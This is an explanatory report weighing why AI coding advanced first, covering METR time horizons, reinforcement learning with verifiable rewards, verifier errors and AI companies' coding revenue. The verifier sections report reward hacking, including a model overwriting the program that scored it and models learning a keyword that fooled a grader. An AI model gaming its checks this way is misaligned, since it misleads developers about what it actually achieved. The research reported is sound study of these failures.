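# Why AI coding advanced first: cheap checking, commercial demand, public code, and what each implies for forecasting and negotiation tools

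## What coding's lead is and what might explain it

Large language models are computer programs that learn to produce text from enormous amounts of it. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell them as general assistants, and one model can draft a letter, answer a chemistry question or repair a piece of software. These skills developed at different times, and programming came early. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the strongest public models could finish software tasks that take a human expert about a working week. The figure comes from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. In the same round of testing, METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff judged none of the designs good enough to use.

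The usual explanation for coding's lead is that a computer can check code at almost no cost by running it to see whether it works. But code is unusual in other ways too. AI companies earn large revenues from it, public websites hold huge quantities of it, and the people who build AI models write it every day.

What happens next in other fields depends partly on which of these factors mattered most. If it was easy checking, AI will be late to gain skills that are hard to check, however much anyone spends on them. If it was customers' money, a government or foundation can speed up the development of better tools for forecasting events, or for helping two parties reach a settlement, by paying for them. If it was public code, funders could instead pay for records of good forecasts and real negotiations for models to learn from. If it was developers' use of their own coding tools, money may matter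 less than getting those developers to rely on a forecasting tool in their own work.

### How a model is made, and where each cause enters

Developers build a model in stages. In pretraining, they collect a very large body of text and code and have the model predict what comes next in each passage. After each prediction, a procedure slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, so that the true continuation becomes a little more probable. Over trillions of words, the model learns grammar, facts and, if the collection includes a lot of code, the conventions of programming languages and the usual fixes for common bugs. Nobody has to grade the predictions, because the text already contains the right answers. What a model learns in pretraining therefore depends on what people have written down and developers can collect.

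A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably carry out a request. Developers correct this with examples of good responses and with human ratings. Most of the argument about coding depends on the next stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). For example, suppose a program has a known fault that makes a set of tests fail. The model attempts many different repairs. A verifier, in this case the test suite, runs each attempt and scores it. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters to make what it did in the successful attempts more likely, and moves on to the next fault. No person reads the repairs, so the loop can run millions of times.

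RLVR can also fail. If the verifier is slow or expensive, the model gets little feedback. If the verifier is easy to fool, the model learns to get high scores without doing the intended work, which researchers call reward hacking. The model also has to succeed sometimes, because if every attempt scores zero, there is nothing to reinforce. RLVR therefore depends on pretraining. A model pretrained on a great deal of code starts with some successes to reinforce, while a model pretrained on very little text about, say, clicking through accounting software may start with almost none.

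Reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. This method is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

Commercial demand influences what AI companies build. They have to decide which practice tasks and graders to write, what to use computing time on, and which of a model's many failings to fix first. A company that expects programmers to pay for its product will favour programming in those decisions.

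### Four candidate causes

Verifiability is how easily, quickly and reliably a person or, ideally, a program can score an attempt at a task. It depends on the task and the tools available for it, not on how much people will pay for software. A task can have some of these qualities without the others. For example, anyone can score a forecast of next year's election easily and with near certainty, but not until next year.

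The abundance of public code refers to how much code, and how much discussion of code, developers can collect for pretraining. Code is both abundant and easy to check automatically, so the two properties are easy to confuse, but plenty of material has only one. Novels exist in vast numbers, but no program can grade a new one. Code in a programming language invented last month is as easy to check as code in any other, even though almost nobody has written anything in it.

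Commercial demand means what customers pay for a skill, or what companies expect them to pay, together with the investment this attracts. Developers' own use is narrower. The people who build coding models also use them at work, so they are customers, testers and judges of their own product. This would be true even without outside customers, and an engineer who sees the model fail at a task knows what went wrong and may be able to fix it. Developers use these models heavily. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) is a study of how much coding agents, models that carry out multi-step programming tasks by themselves, speed up the company's own research. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, puts the highest bills for such agents at $23,000 a day for a single researcher.

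These causes are defined separately, but they reinforce one another. Companies use money to buy graders and to pay people to write training data that the public archive lacks. Heavy spending on code is therefore not enough to show whether the money or the checking produced the result, since much of the money may have been spent on checking.

### How far ahead coding is

METR's time horizon offers a way to measure coding's lead. It is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Percentage scores don't work for this comparison because 70% on a programming test and 70% on a law test may reflect very different abilities.

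METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do a set of tasks as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable human times it uses estimates. It then gives each model six runs at every task, looks for reward hacking among the runs, and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time. With $h$ for the model's horizon and $t$ for the time a task takes a person, the curve is

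$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

When $t$ equals $h$, the chance of success is one half. The slope $\beta$ sets how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. It averages about 0.6 on METR's software tasks, so each doubling of length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. A model with a two-hour horizon would complete about 65% of one-hour tasks and 35% of four-hour ones. For 80% reliability, tasks can be only about a fifth as long as the horizon, or around 24 minutes in this case.

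The name misleads people because a two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, and the model usually finishes several times faster. The model's chance of success also varies among tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each one. GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, and METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who knew the code might finish it much sooner.

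When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the horizon on software tasks had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps every four months since 2024. That July, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied the method to nine existing benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks with published scores) to see whether software was unusual. Many of the scores were only overall percentages, so METR assumed the usual slope of 0.6 and solved for the horizon that would produce each score, allowing for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions.

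Programming shared its lead with mathematics contests and difficult science questions. All three had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, doubling every two to six months, and METR's own software suite fell in the middle of the group. Computer use, meaning the operation of websites and desktop programs as an office worker would, had horizons 40 to 100 times shorter, but they grew at a similar rate. Self-driving improved more slowly. METR counted an hour on the road without the driver having to take over from Tesla's system as success at an hour-long task, and by that measure the horizon doubled only about 0.6 times a year. (Waymo, a rival, is probably far ahead of Tesla but does not publish the data METR would need.) METR gave no horizon for video understanding because longer videos were hardly any harder for the models.

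Time horizons on software tasks have since grown too long for the test suite to measure reliably. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval for the second estimate runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had guessed in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March thought that much too conservative. The old suite had too few long tasks, and METR (2026) had timed people on only five of the 31 that took eight hours or more. By May, METR was warning that any estimate above 16 hours was unreliable.

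*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results in November with longer and more open-ended tasks, and is the source of the working-week figure for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Faisal, citing The Information, gives a doubling time of 3.6 months and adds that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. Doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold rise in a year. The forum post *METR Time Horizons*, written after METR's January update, had already found growth of about tenfold a year, up from roughly threefold before 2024. It predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on computation, but if the November estimate is right, the slowdown had not yet begun.

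### A shared lead, and two meanings of "ahead"

Coding was one of a group of skills that improved early, so explanations that refer only to code face a problem. Few people pay for solutions to contest mathematics, yet models improved at it about as fast as at programming, or faster. Anyone who attributes the progress in coding to revenue must either find another cause for the progress in mathematics or argue that training on code made models better at mathematics too.

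Newer comparisons put mathematics and software engineering close together. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI uses to combine many benchmarks into one score. GPT-6 Astra scores a record 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167. Astra's two scores rest on different benchmarks, so they don't establish that it is better at mathematics than at software. The safer reading is that the leading companies have slightly different strengths within the same group of skills.

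A field can also lead in level, with a longer horizon today, or in rate, with a horizon that doubles more often. If two fields double equally often, the ratio and the delay between their horizons stay constant. For example, if both horizons double every four months, a field whose horizon is 50 times shorter trails by about 5.6 doublings, or some 23 months. This agrees with METR's description of computer use as about two years behind. Driving's horizon doubles 0.6 times a year rather than three, so it falls further behind by a factor of about five every year.

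A constant delay would fit with coding having had a head start, perhaps from its huge public archive, and general advances now improving AI's performance in every field together. A growing gap would need a cause that still drives progress in coding but is weak or missing elsewhere. That cause could be RLVR, or revenue that companies keep reinvesting in coding.

The evidence on rates is also more robust than the evidence on levels. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworks METR's software data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size could not close a 40- to 100-fold gap, but it could easily reorder software, mathematics and science questions, so there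 is little point in asking which of those is first.

However, some doublings of the time horizon may be harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people about 2 minutes and those that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If the same is true outside software, a field whose horizon is moving through this range will seem to be catching up fast, and may then slow down.

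Computer use was in about that position in 2025, with a horizon of roughly two minutes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* now reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a newer set of desktop tasks. A percentage on new tasks can't be converted into a horizon, so the score doesn't show whether computer use has gained on coding or only kept pace with it. If it only kept pace, its horizon would have grown from two minutes to about 45 in a year and a half.

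### What the benchmarks leave out

METR acknowledges the main weakness of its comparison, which is that running and grading a benchmark task usually costs very little, so companies can readily use reinforcement learning to raise their models' scores. It adds that researchers may pick fields where they expect progress soon. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, barely appear in the nine benchmarks. Some of the human completion times are also rough. For one set of programming problems, they are based on one METR researcher's memory of practising for job interviews.

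Apart from driving, everything METR compared was easy to score, so the comparison cannot show what happens when scoring is hard. It does show that easy scoring was not enough for a field to keep pace with coding, since programs could also grade computer use, which still lagged by two years. OSWorld, the paper that introduced the original desktop benchmark, reports inaccurate mouse clicks in more than three quarters of the failures sampled, which suggests that models could often plan a task but not carry it out. METR doubts that clicking errors fully explain the lag, because models did as badly on a benchmark of web tasks that let them read a page's underlying structure.

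Coding's lead shrinks when the work is less tidy. METR's software tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a program to mark the result, and METR found that performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole. Reports from inside the companies are consistent with this. According to Udinmwen, agents at OpenAI complete 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help. They manage 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex jobs on inference code, the software that runs a finished model. The 46% success rate implies a horizon of perhaps two or three hours, compared with a working week on METR's suite. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks are not matched, but it suggests a gap of more than ten times within computing, nearly as large as the gap between coding and computer use in 2025.

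Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues for a larger discrepancy. Naam calculates that, at 80% reliability, horizons projected from METR's chart are 33 times as long as those on real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. The exact multiples are doubtful because the projected horizons are extrapolated from the Epoch index, not measured by METR. The direction of the discrepancy is harder to dispute. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own staff, and none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

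There is barely a trend to compare for work that can't be checked. Newsroom America reports that on METR's test-design task, the best models have moved in a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar". Nobody can turn that into a doubling time, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish. If easy checking put coding ahead, the gap between coding and this kind of work should be widening, but nobody has yet measured how fast it is changing.

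## The case for cheap checking

The best-known argument that coding advanced first because it is easy to check comes from *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, by Jason Wei, who helped create OpenAI's o1 model. Wei starts from the fact that some answers are much easier to check than to find. A sudoku can take an hour to solve and a minute to check. Engineers need years to build a website like Instagram, but anyone can quickly tell whether it works. For other tasks, checking is harder. Checking every claim in an essay can take longer than writing it, and a new diet takes a sentence to propose and years to test.

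Wei's "verifier's law" holds that developers can train AI more easily on tasks whose results are easier to check, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei lists five conditions that make a task easy to verify: people agree on what a good solution is, which Wei calls objective truth; checking one solution takes seconds; a computer can check many solutions at once; the score closely tracks the solution's quality, with little noise; and the score ranks solutions from worse to better instead of only marking them right or wrong.

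These conditions matter because training consists of many small adjustments, and a task that meets all five allows a great many of them, each based on good information. Wei's evidence for the law is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has since solved most of them. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because, as Wei also points out, benchmarks that are slow or subjective to score rarely become popular, so the record holds few hard-to-check tasks for comparison. The law is also hard to disprove because it applies only to solvable tasks. When AI fails at a checkable task, a defender can say that the task was not yet solvable.

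Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, reaches a similar view in *Verifiability* by asking what a model can practise. He argues that the best guide to which jobs computers would take over in the 1980s was whether someone could write down the rules, as with bookkeeping, whereas the best guide for AI is whether someone can check the result. For a model to practise a task, the task must be resettable, so that each attempt can start afresh; efficient, so that the model can make many attempts; and rewardable, so that an automated process can score each one. Wei's list doesn't include resetting. A trader whose large order has moved the market, for example, can measure the profit exactly but can't go back and try a different order. On tasks that don't meet these requirements, Karpathy thinks models can improve only if skills happen to carry over from other training or by imitating examples.

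### A bug fix, condition by condition

Suppose a calendar program crashes when someone born on 29 February asks for the date of their next birthday. A developer gives a model the code and the bug report, and the model writes a patch (a proposed change to the code). SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bug reports from public software projects, scores such a patch with two sets of tests, according to Epoch AI. The first set fails on the faulty code and should pass after the repair. The second set already passes and should still pass afterward, so a patch gets no credit if it fixes leap-day birthdays but breaks other birthdays.

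The bug fix meets all three of Karpathy's conditions. A program can restore the original files in moments, so every attempt starts from the same faulty code. Thousands of attempts can run at once, and the main cost is computing time. The tests return a score without anyone reading the patch. The bug fix also meets Wei's conditions of speed and scale for the same reasons, although a large project's full test suite may take much longer than a few seconds.

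Tests are less reliable as a guide to objective truth. Everyone agrees that the program shouldn't crash, but in a year without a 29 February, a birthday on that date could fall on 28 February or 1 March. Whoever wrote the test chose one, and a patch that follows the other convention will fail. OpenAI has found this problem in real benchmarks, where developers write tests to confirm one specific change and those tests can reject other valid solutions.

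A single bug fix also lacks a continuous score, because the patch either passes or fails. Trainers can give partial credit for the share of tests passed, and Wei suggests averaging pass-or-fail results over many examples. Low noise is the most doubtful condition, because a patch can pass every test and still be wrong. For example, it might return the right answer only for the birth date in the test.

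The bug fix is easy to check only because somebody has already written tests. As Wei says, checking code by reading it is tedious, and good tests written in advance remove most of that labour. An answer key does the same for a mathematics contest. How easy a task is to check therefore depends partly on whether people have prepared a way to check it. Software had an advantage because programmers were already writing tests to protect their own projects, and benchmark builders could collect them.

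Easy checks also help after training. A coding agent can run the tests, read the error message and try again before anyone sees its work. Google's AlphaEvolve generates many candidate solutions to a single problem, scores them automatically and builds on the best ones. One of Wei's examples is finding the smallest hexagon that will hold 11 smaller ones of equal size. The method doesn't have to work on any other problem, because people want this one solved.

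### How a score changes the model

A common form of RLVR has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the attempts with one another. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of verifier error, give the formula. If attempt $i$ receives reward $r_i$, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, its weight in training is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

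where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. (In practice, trainers add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.)

Say the model makes eight attempts at the leap-day bug and two pass. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each pass gets a weight of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or +1.73, and each failure gets −0.25 / 0.433, or −0.58. The training procedure then makes the steps in the two successful attempts more likely and the steps in the six failures less likely, in proportion to those weights. Other results for a group of eight give the following:

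| Attempts that pass | Weight of each pass | Weight of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

A rare success has a large effect, but when all eight attempts fail, every attempt gets a weight of zero and the model learns nothing, even if the tests are accurate and easy to run. A model that succeeds on 5% of attempts will fail all eight about 66% of the time, and one that succeeds on 1% will do so about 92% of the time. This is why RLVR depends so heavily on pretraining.

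A model also learns nothing when every attempt passes. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to explain why a set of access rules would allow or block a request. One of their verifiers checked only whether the model named the right decision. The model soon did so every time, and 137 of the 150 training steps then produced no learning signal. Its reasons did not improve. When they used a verifier that scored the reasons exactly, the quality of the reasons rose from 0.731 to an average of 0.871, where 1 is perfect. Similarly, a coding model learns nothing more from a test suite it always passes, even if its code is slow or hard to read.

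The timing of RLVR fits recent progress better than it fits coding's early start. RLVR became a major stage of training in 2025, according to Karpathy's review of that year (quoted in Willison, 2025). It could explain much of the recent acceleration in METR's time horizon, but the earlier growth must have had another cause.

### When the check is wrong

A verifier can mistakenly pass bad work (a false positive) or reject good work (a false negative). *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a study of RLVR with unreliable rewards, used Python programming tasks because imperfect checking is normal in programming, where tests often miss unusual cases.

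On hard tasks, even a fairly low rate of false positives can mean that most rewards go to wrong answers. Suppose a model repairs a bug correctly in 5% of attempts, and the tests pass every correct repair but also 10% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, 50 are correct, and 95 of the 950 wrong ones also pass. The model is rewarded for 145 attempts, and only 34% of those are correct. If the model's success rate were 50%, 91% of the rewarded attempts would be correct. Test quality matters most on tasks the model can barely do, which are also the ones where it has most to learn.

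However, the model may still learn the right thing when two thirds of its rewards are mistakes. In this example, a correct repair always earns a reward and a wrong one earns it only a tenth of the time, so correct repairs still have the advantage. Gupta and Joshi express this as

$$J = 1 - \rho^{+} - \rho^{-}$$

where $\rho^{+}$ is the rate of false positives and $\rho^{-}$ the rate of false negatives. If the mistakes are random, the learning signal shrinks in proportion to $J$, here 0.9. At zero the rewards carry no information, and below zero they push the model the wrong way. The two errors are not equally costly, though. In experiments with code where $J$ was 0.3, the model ended with a score of 14.6 when false positives dominated and 16.0 when false negatives did. With accurate rewards it reached 20.8.

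The calculation no longer holds when the verifier's mistakes follow a pattern that the model can reproduce. Gupta and Joshi describe an arithmetic experiment in which the verifier wrongly passed any answer containing the word "python". Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a sound verifier, because the model learned to produce the word instead of the answer. The model did not exploit a flaw that worked only half the time. Gupta and Joshi conclude from the 58 studies that the damage depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the model can find an error and repeat it.

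Tests for code have many such errors. In one study in the review, a program searched for incorrect patches that would still pass the tests, and it found one for 28.5% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks sampled. Epoch AI estimates that only 5% to 10% of the benchmark's tasks are flawed, but that figure measures something different, because a task can have a clear description and a correct solution and still have tests that an incorrect patch can pass.

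A model that can edit the tests has an even easier way to cheat. In another of the studies, a small model called Phi-4-mini could overwrite the program that scored it. It did so in 99.9% of attempts and solved only 1.2% of the problems. Researchers cut the cheating rate to 24.9% and raised real success to 12% by giving less weight to attempts in which the model's internal activity resembled cheating.

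Models don't always exploit weak tests. When researchers trained a model on basic Python problems with leaky tests, the leaks inflated its training score by about eight points, but its accuracy on other problems barely changed, and the share of answers wrongly rewarded did not grow over 800 steps. In another experiment, only two of eight models learned to hack the tests without first seeing examples of hacking. How far these results apply to the strongest models is unclear. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used one from Alibaba's Qwen family, few used a large model, and none trained agents on long tasks.

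### Passing tests and acceptable software

A more basic objection is that tests cover only part of what makes software good, even when nobody games them. METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 patches that five AI models had written for the benchmark's tasks. The maintainers, who decide which changes their projects accept, did not know which patches came from a model. They would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

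That estimate allows for disagreement among reviewers. METR also resubmitted 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, and the maintainers approved only 68% of them. Relative to that baseline, the models' test scores were still about 24 percentage points higher than their approval rates. Some rejected patches failed to fix the bug or broke other code, and more thorough tests might have caught those. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions, and those faults are much harder to test for.

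The gap between passing tests and producing usable code seems to widen as tasks get larger. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of a different set of tasks, but none of the patches that METR then reviewed by hand was ready to use. The original human solutions in that study averaged more than 500 changed lines, compared with about 17 in the 2026 sample.

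METR doesn't conclude that models are incapable of writing acceptable patches. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor usually revises a patch after the first review. Better instructions might have prevented many rejections. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the result may not hold for today's models.

The study also offers a small test of verifier's law within coding. If models improve fastest at what a program can score, test results should rise faster than maintainers' approval. Test results did rise faster, by 9.6 percentage points a year, but the difference was only weakly significant. It shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR counted only models that had been the best available on release. METR also found that the step from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly an improvement in code quality,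 which the benchmark's tests don't score. Either Anthropic had some other way to train for quality, or quality improved as a side effect of other training.

In *How to fully automate software engineering*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) argue that tests leave out much of an engineer's job. It is far easier to grade whether a patch passes a comprehensive set of tests than whether code will be easy to maintain, whether an early decision will cause trouble later, or whether the model has understood a customer who can't say exactly what they want. They suggest that software engineering may be among the first white-collar jobs that AI partly automates and among the last that it automates completely. The three founded Mechanize, which builds training environments, so they have a commercial interest in this argument. It is still consistent with verifier's law, since they expect models to improve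 at the rest of the job once somebody finds a way to grade it.

People aren't perfect verifiers of code either. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined changes by coding agents that were supposed to make software run faster. It measured 30 changes that maintainers had accepted. Of these, 18 delivered the intended speedup, while nine made no significant difference or made things worse. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the change also passed on the old code, so they could not show that the change had worked. An automatic check that timed the program before and after each change would have done better here than the human reviewers.

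### Whether a partial check is enough

Defenders of the cheap-checking view can accept all this and reply that a verifier only has to be good enough to improve the model. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) tested this in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, using short Python problems with three tests each. They trained Qwen3 8B, a small model, on 374 problems and measured it on 90 others. With accurate scoring, its average score rose from 0.487 to a peak of 0.900 during training, where 1 means it passed every test.

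They then deliberately reversed every test result in a random share of the groups of attempts, so that passes became failures and failures became passes. With 20% of groups reversed, the model finished within one percentage point of its result under accurate scoring, and with 30% within about two. Performance dropped substantially at 40%. The model could still learn with 20% of groups reversed because, although those groups pushed it in exactly the wrong direction, the other 80% pushed it in the right one, leaving an average push in the right direction at 60% of full strength.

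The result has limits. There were too few training runs to rule out a loss of nearly three points at a 20% error rate. Reversing the results of individual attempts did more harm than reversing whole groups, even at a rate of 10%. Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with an AI judge that predicted whether each test would pass. Training with a 30-billion-parameter judge produced a model that scored 0.871, compared with 0.704 for a 4-billion-parameter judge. Most importantly, the main experiments used new random errors every time a problem came up, so there was no lasting blind spot that training could teach the model to exploit. The experiments support the claim that random mistakes are tolerable, but they do little to address the worry about reward hacking.

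The reply is stronger if developers can find and repair blind spots. Gupta and Joshi report that an automated process repaired nine of 11 hackable coding tasks for $3.60 in total. In another study, repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the wrongly rewarded solutions. Models can also write verifiers for tasks that have none. *Veritas* (2026) presents a system that does this. On four benchmarks, its verdicts matched those of the official tests more closely than seven rival systems' did. On one benchmark of command-line tasks, the generated verifiers erred mainly by rejecting correct work, while the official tests more often accepted wrong work. Rejecting correct work is the less harmful error in training, but nobody has yet tested whether models trained with *Veritas* improve more.

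Repairs to tests can also go wrong. In one study that Gupta and Joshi reviewed, 61.9% of the replacement tests written by language models rejected the known correct solution. Developers can easily catch this kind of mistake by running the new test on a solution that is known to work. They have no equally quick way to find errors in a checklist for grading business strategy. Being able to check tests easily may have contributed more to coding's lead than having perfect tests.

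### Which jobs the theory favours

If cheap checking explains coding's lead, AI should be nearly as advanced in other work that is equally easy to practise. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) offers a way to identify such work. Its RL Feasibility Index rates 17,951 tasks from a US government database of 894 occupations by how practical it would be to train a language model on each through reinforcement learning.

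A language model does the rating. Tasks that need a human body, such as laying stone, score zero, and this removes 43.9% of those rated. The model rates each remaining task from 1 to 10 on eight dimensions:

- how objectively someone can verify the result
- how cheaply software can simulate the setting
- how much of the relevant information the model can see
- how little the task varies from one case to the next
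- how short the chain of decisions is
- how quickly and specifically feedback arrives
- whether the model can work through software commands instead of a screen
- whether the task leaves a concrete product that someone can inspect

The index averages the eight ratings and rescales them to run from 0 to 100, so a task with an average rating of 6 scores 55.6. An occupation's score is the average of its tasks' scores, weighted by importance.

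Computing and mathematical occupations have the highest average of any group, at 56.1, followed by office and administrative jobs at 53.2 and business and finance at 50.4. The highest individual occupations are mostly clerical, with data entry keyers first at 76.1 and payroll clerks third at 75.2. The only computing job in the top ten is data warehousing specialist, in tenth place.

This ranking is a problem for the view that ease of training alone put coding ahead. It gives computing a lead of only three points over office work, whereas METR's 2025 comparison put computer use far behind software. But the index only estimates where reinforcement learning could work, and Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink leave the comparison with observed automation for later, so it doesn't test the theory. It also doesn't measure how good AI already is at payroll. A simple job could score highly because its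 tasks are narrow and repetitive, while coding's lead is that AI can do work that takes people hours or days.

The ratings may also be biased towards code, because the scoring guide given to the models uses code that compiles as its example of a result that a program can verify with certainty. Two other language models gave nearly the same ranking of occupations, with correlations of about 0.97. The ranking therefore doesn't depend on the quirks of a single model, but it could still reflect biases common to all three.

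Wei and Karpathy both treat checking as only part of the explanation. According to *Jason Wei — 3 Key Ideas in AI in 2025*, a summary of a Stanford talk, Wei also expects faster progress on tasks that are digital, easy for people, or rich in data. A single clear measure of success can make up for scarce data, because the model can then generate its own training data.

Karpathy has changed the original account more. In a post about a talk to company founders, Karpathy (2026) asks how the same model can reorganize 100,000 lines of code yet advise someone to walk to the car wash to wash their car. Karpathy now considers verifiability only part of the answer, because expected revenue also influences which tasks AI companies include in reinforcement learning. Karpathy's *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, which a language model wrote and Karpathy checked and published, gives a rough formula that multiplies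 verifiability by training attention, data coverage and economic value. By that formula, AI could improve more slowly at payroll than at code, even if both were equally easy to check, if no leading company had made payroll a priority. Karpathy is "still not 100% satisfied" with the explanation.

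## The case for demand from customers and from developers themselves

Payroll and code may be about equally easy to train a model on, but AI companies have much stronger reasons to care about code. Programmers and their employers pay for models that write it, and AI companies' own engineers need code to build the next model. Each reason would hold without the other. For example, a company with no outside customers would still want a model that could write its training software.

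The two explanations also lead to different forecasts. If customers' money matters most, AI should move quickly into accounting, law or medicine once sales there look large enough. If developers' own use matters more, AI should advance fastest at the work people do inside AI companies, including research that nobody outside would buy.

### What coding earns

*Coding is a Meta-Task* (Miessler, 2026) makes the simple commercial argument that AI companies probably concentrate on coding because "it makes money." Anthropic's S-1, the document that US companies must publish before selling shares to the public, shows how much money is involved. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), which covers the October 2026 filing, reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, 14 times as much as a year earlier.

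Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, opened to the public in May 2025. By February 2026 its run-rate revenue, which is recent sales scaled up to a full year, had passed $2.5 billion, according to an Anthropic announcement that Willison (2026) quotes. The whole company's run rate that month was $14 billion, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, so Claude Code brought in about 18% of it. Since the end of 2025, the company's run rate had risen by $5 billion and Claude Code's had more than doubled, so Claude Code supplied at least a quarter of the increase.

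Coding's full share was probably higher than 18%, because programmers also use Claude through other companies' editors. Office workers seem to spend much less. Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, reports that people who use Anthropic's enterprise product for work other than coding average less than $75 a month. A thousand of them would bring in under $900,000 a year. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's heaviest internal user of coding agents runs up $23,000 a day, which would reach $900,000 in about 39 days. This compares an average customer with an extreme case, but it shows why a company might value one busy programmer over many office workers.

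OpenAI's annualized revenue passed $40 billion in August 2026, according to Financial Times figures quoted in Willison (2026), *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*. Revenue had risen 35% in less than two months, helped by the launch of GPT-5.6 in July, which shows how quickly customers respond to a better model. The total covers everything OpenAI sells, so it doesn't show how much came from code.

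The main problem with the commercial explanation is timing. Models' time horizons on software tasks had been doubling since 2019, and Anthropic's run rate for all its products was only $87 million in January 2024. Sales of coding tools came too late to pay for the early progress. Expected sales could have attracted the investment instead, which is why Karpathy's version is about expected revenue. But that version is harder to disprove, since in hindsight almost any skill a company worked on can look like one it expected to sell.

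Money has a clearer role in keeping coding ahead now. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on computation. It has also signed computing contracts worth $630 billion, Tully reports, and must pay about 70% of that whether or not it uses the capacity. It therefore needs customers who will buy enormous amounts of computation, and coding agents that work for hours at a time use a lot of it.

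### How expected sales become practice

A company that expects to sell a skill can buy training environments where a model practices it. These are simulated settings that come with tasks and a grader. For an Epoch AI newsletter, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at companies that make these environments or train models on them. In one typical environment, a model repairs a software project until its tests pass. In others, it looks for the cheapest two-bedroom listing on a copy of Airbnb or builds a summary table in a copy of Excel.

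Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, though in rare cases an especially complex software task can cost $20,000. A simple copy of a website also costs about $20,000, while a faithful copy of a product as complicated as Slack, the office messaging service, can cost around $300,000. Exclusive rights multiply the price by four or five. The buyer also pays for the computation used in the model's attempts, which Mechanize estimates at about $2,400 per task.

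Suppose a company wants its model to practise on a copy of a travel booking site. The copy costs $20,000, and 200 tasks at $500 each cost $100,000. Computation at $2,400 a task adds $480,000, or 80% of the $600,000 total. A badly made task therefore wastes $2,400 of computation as well as the $500 spent on the task itself.

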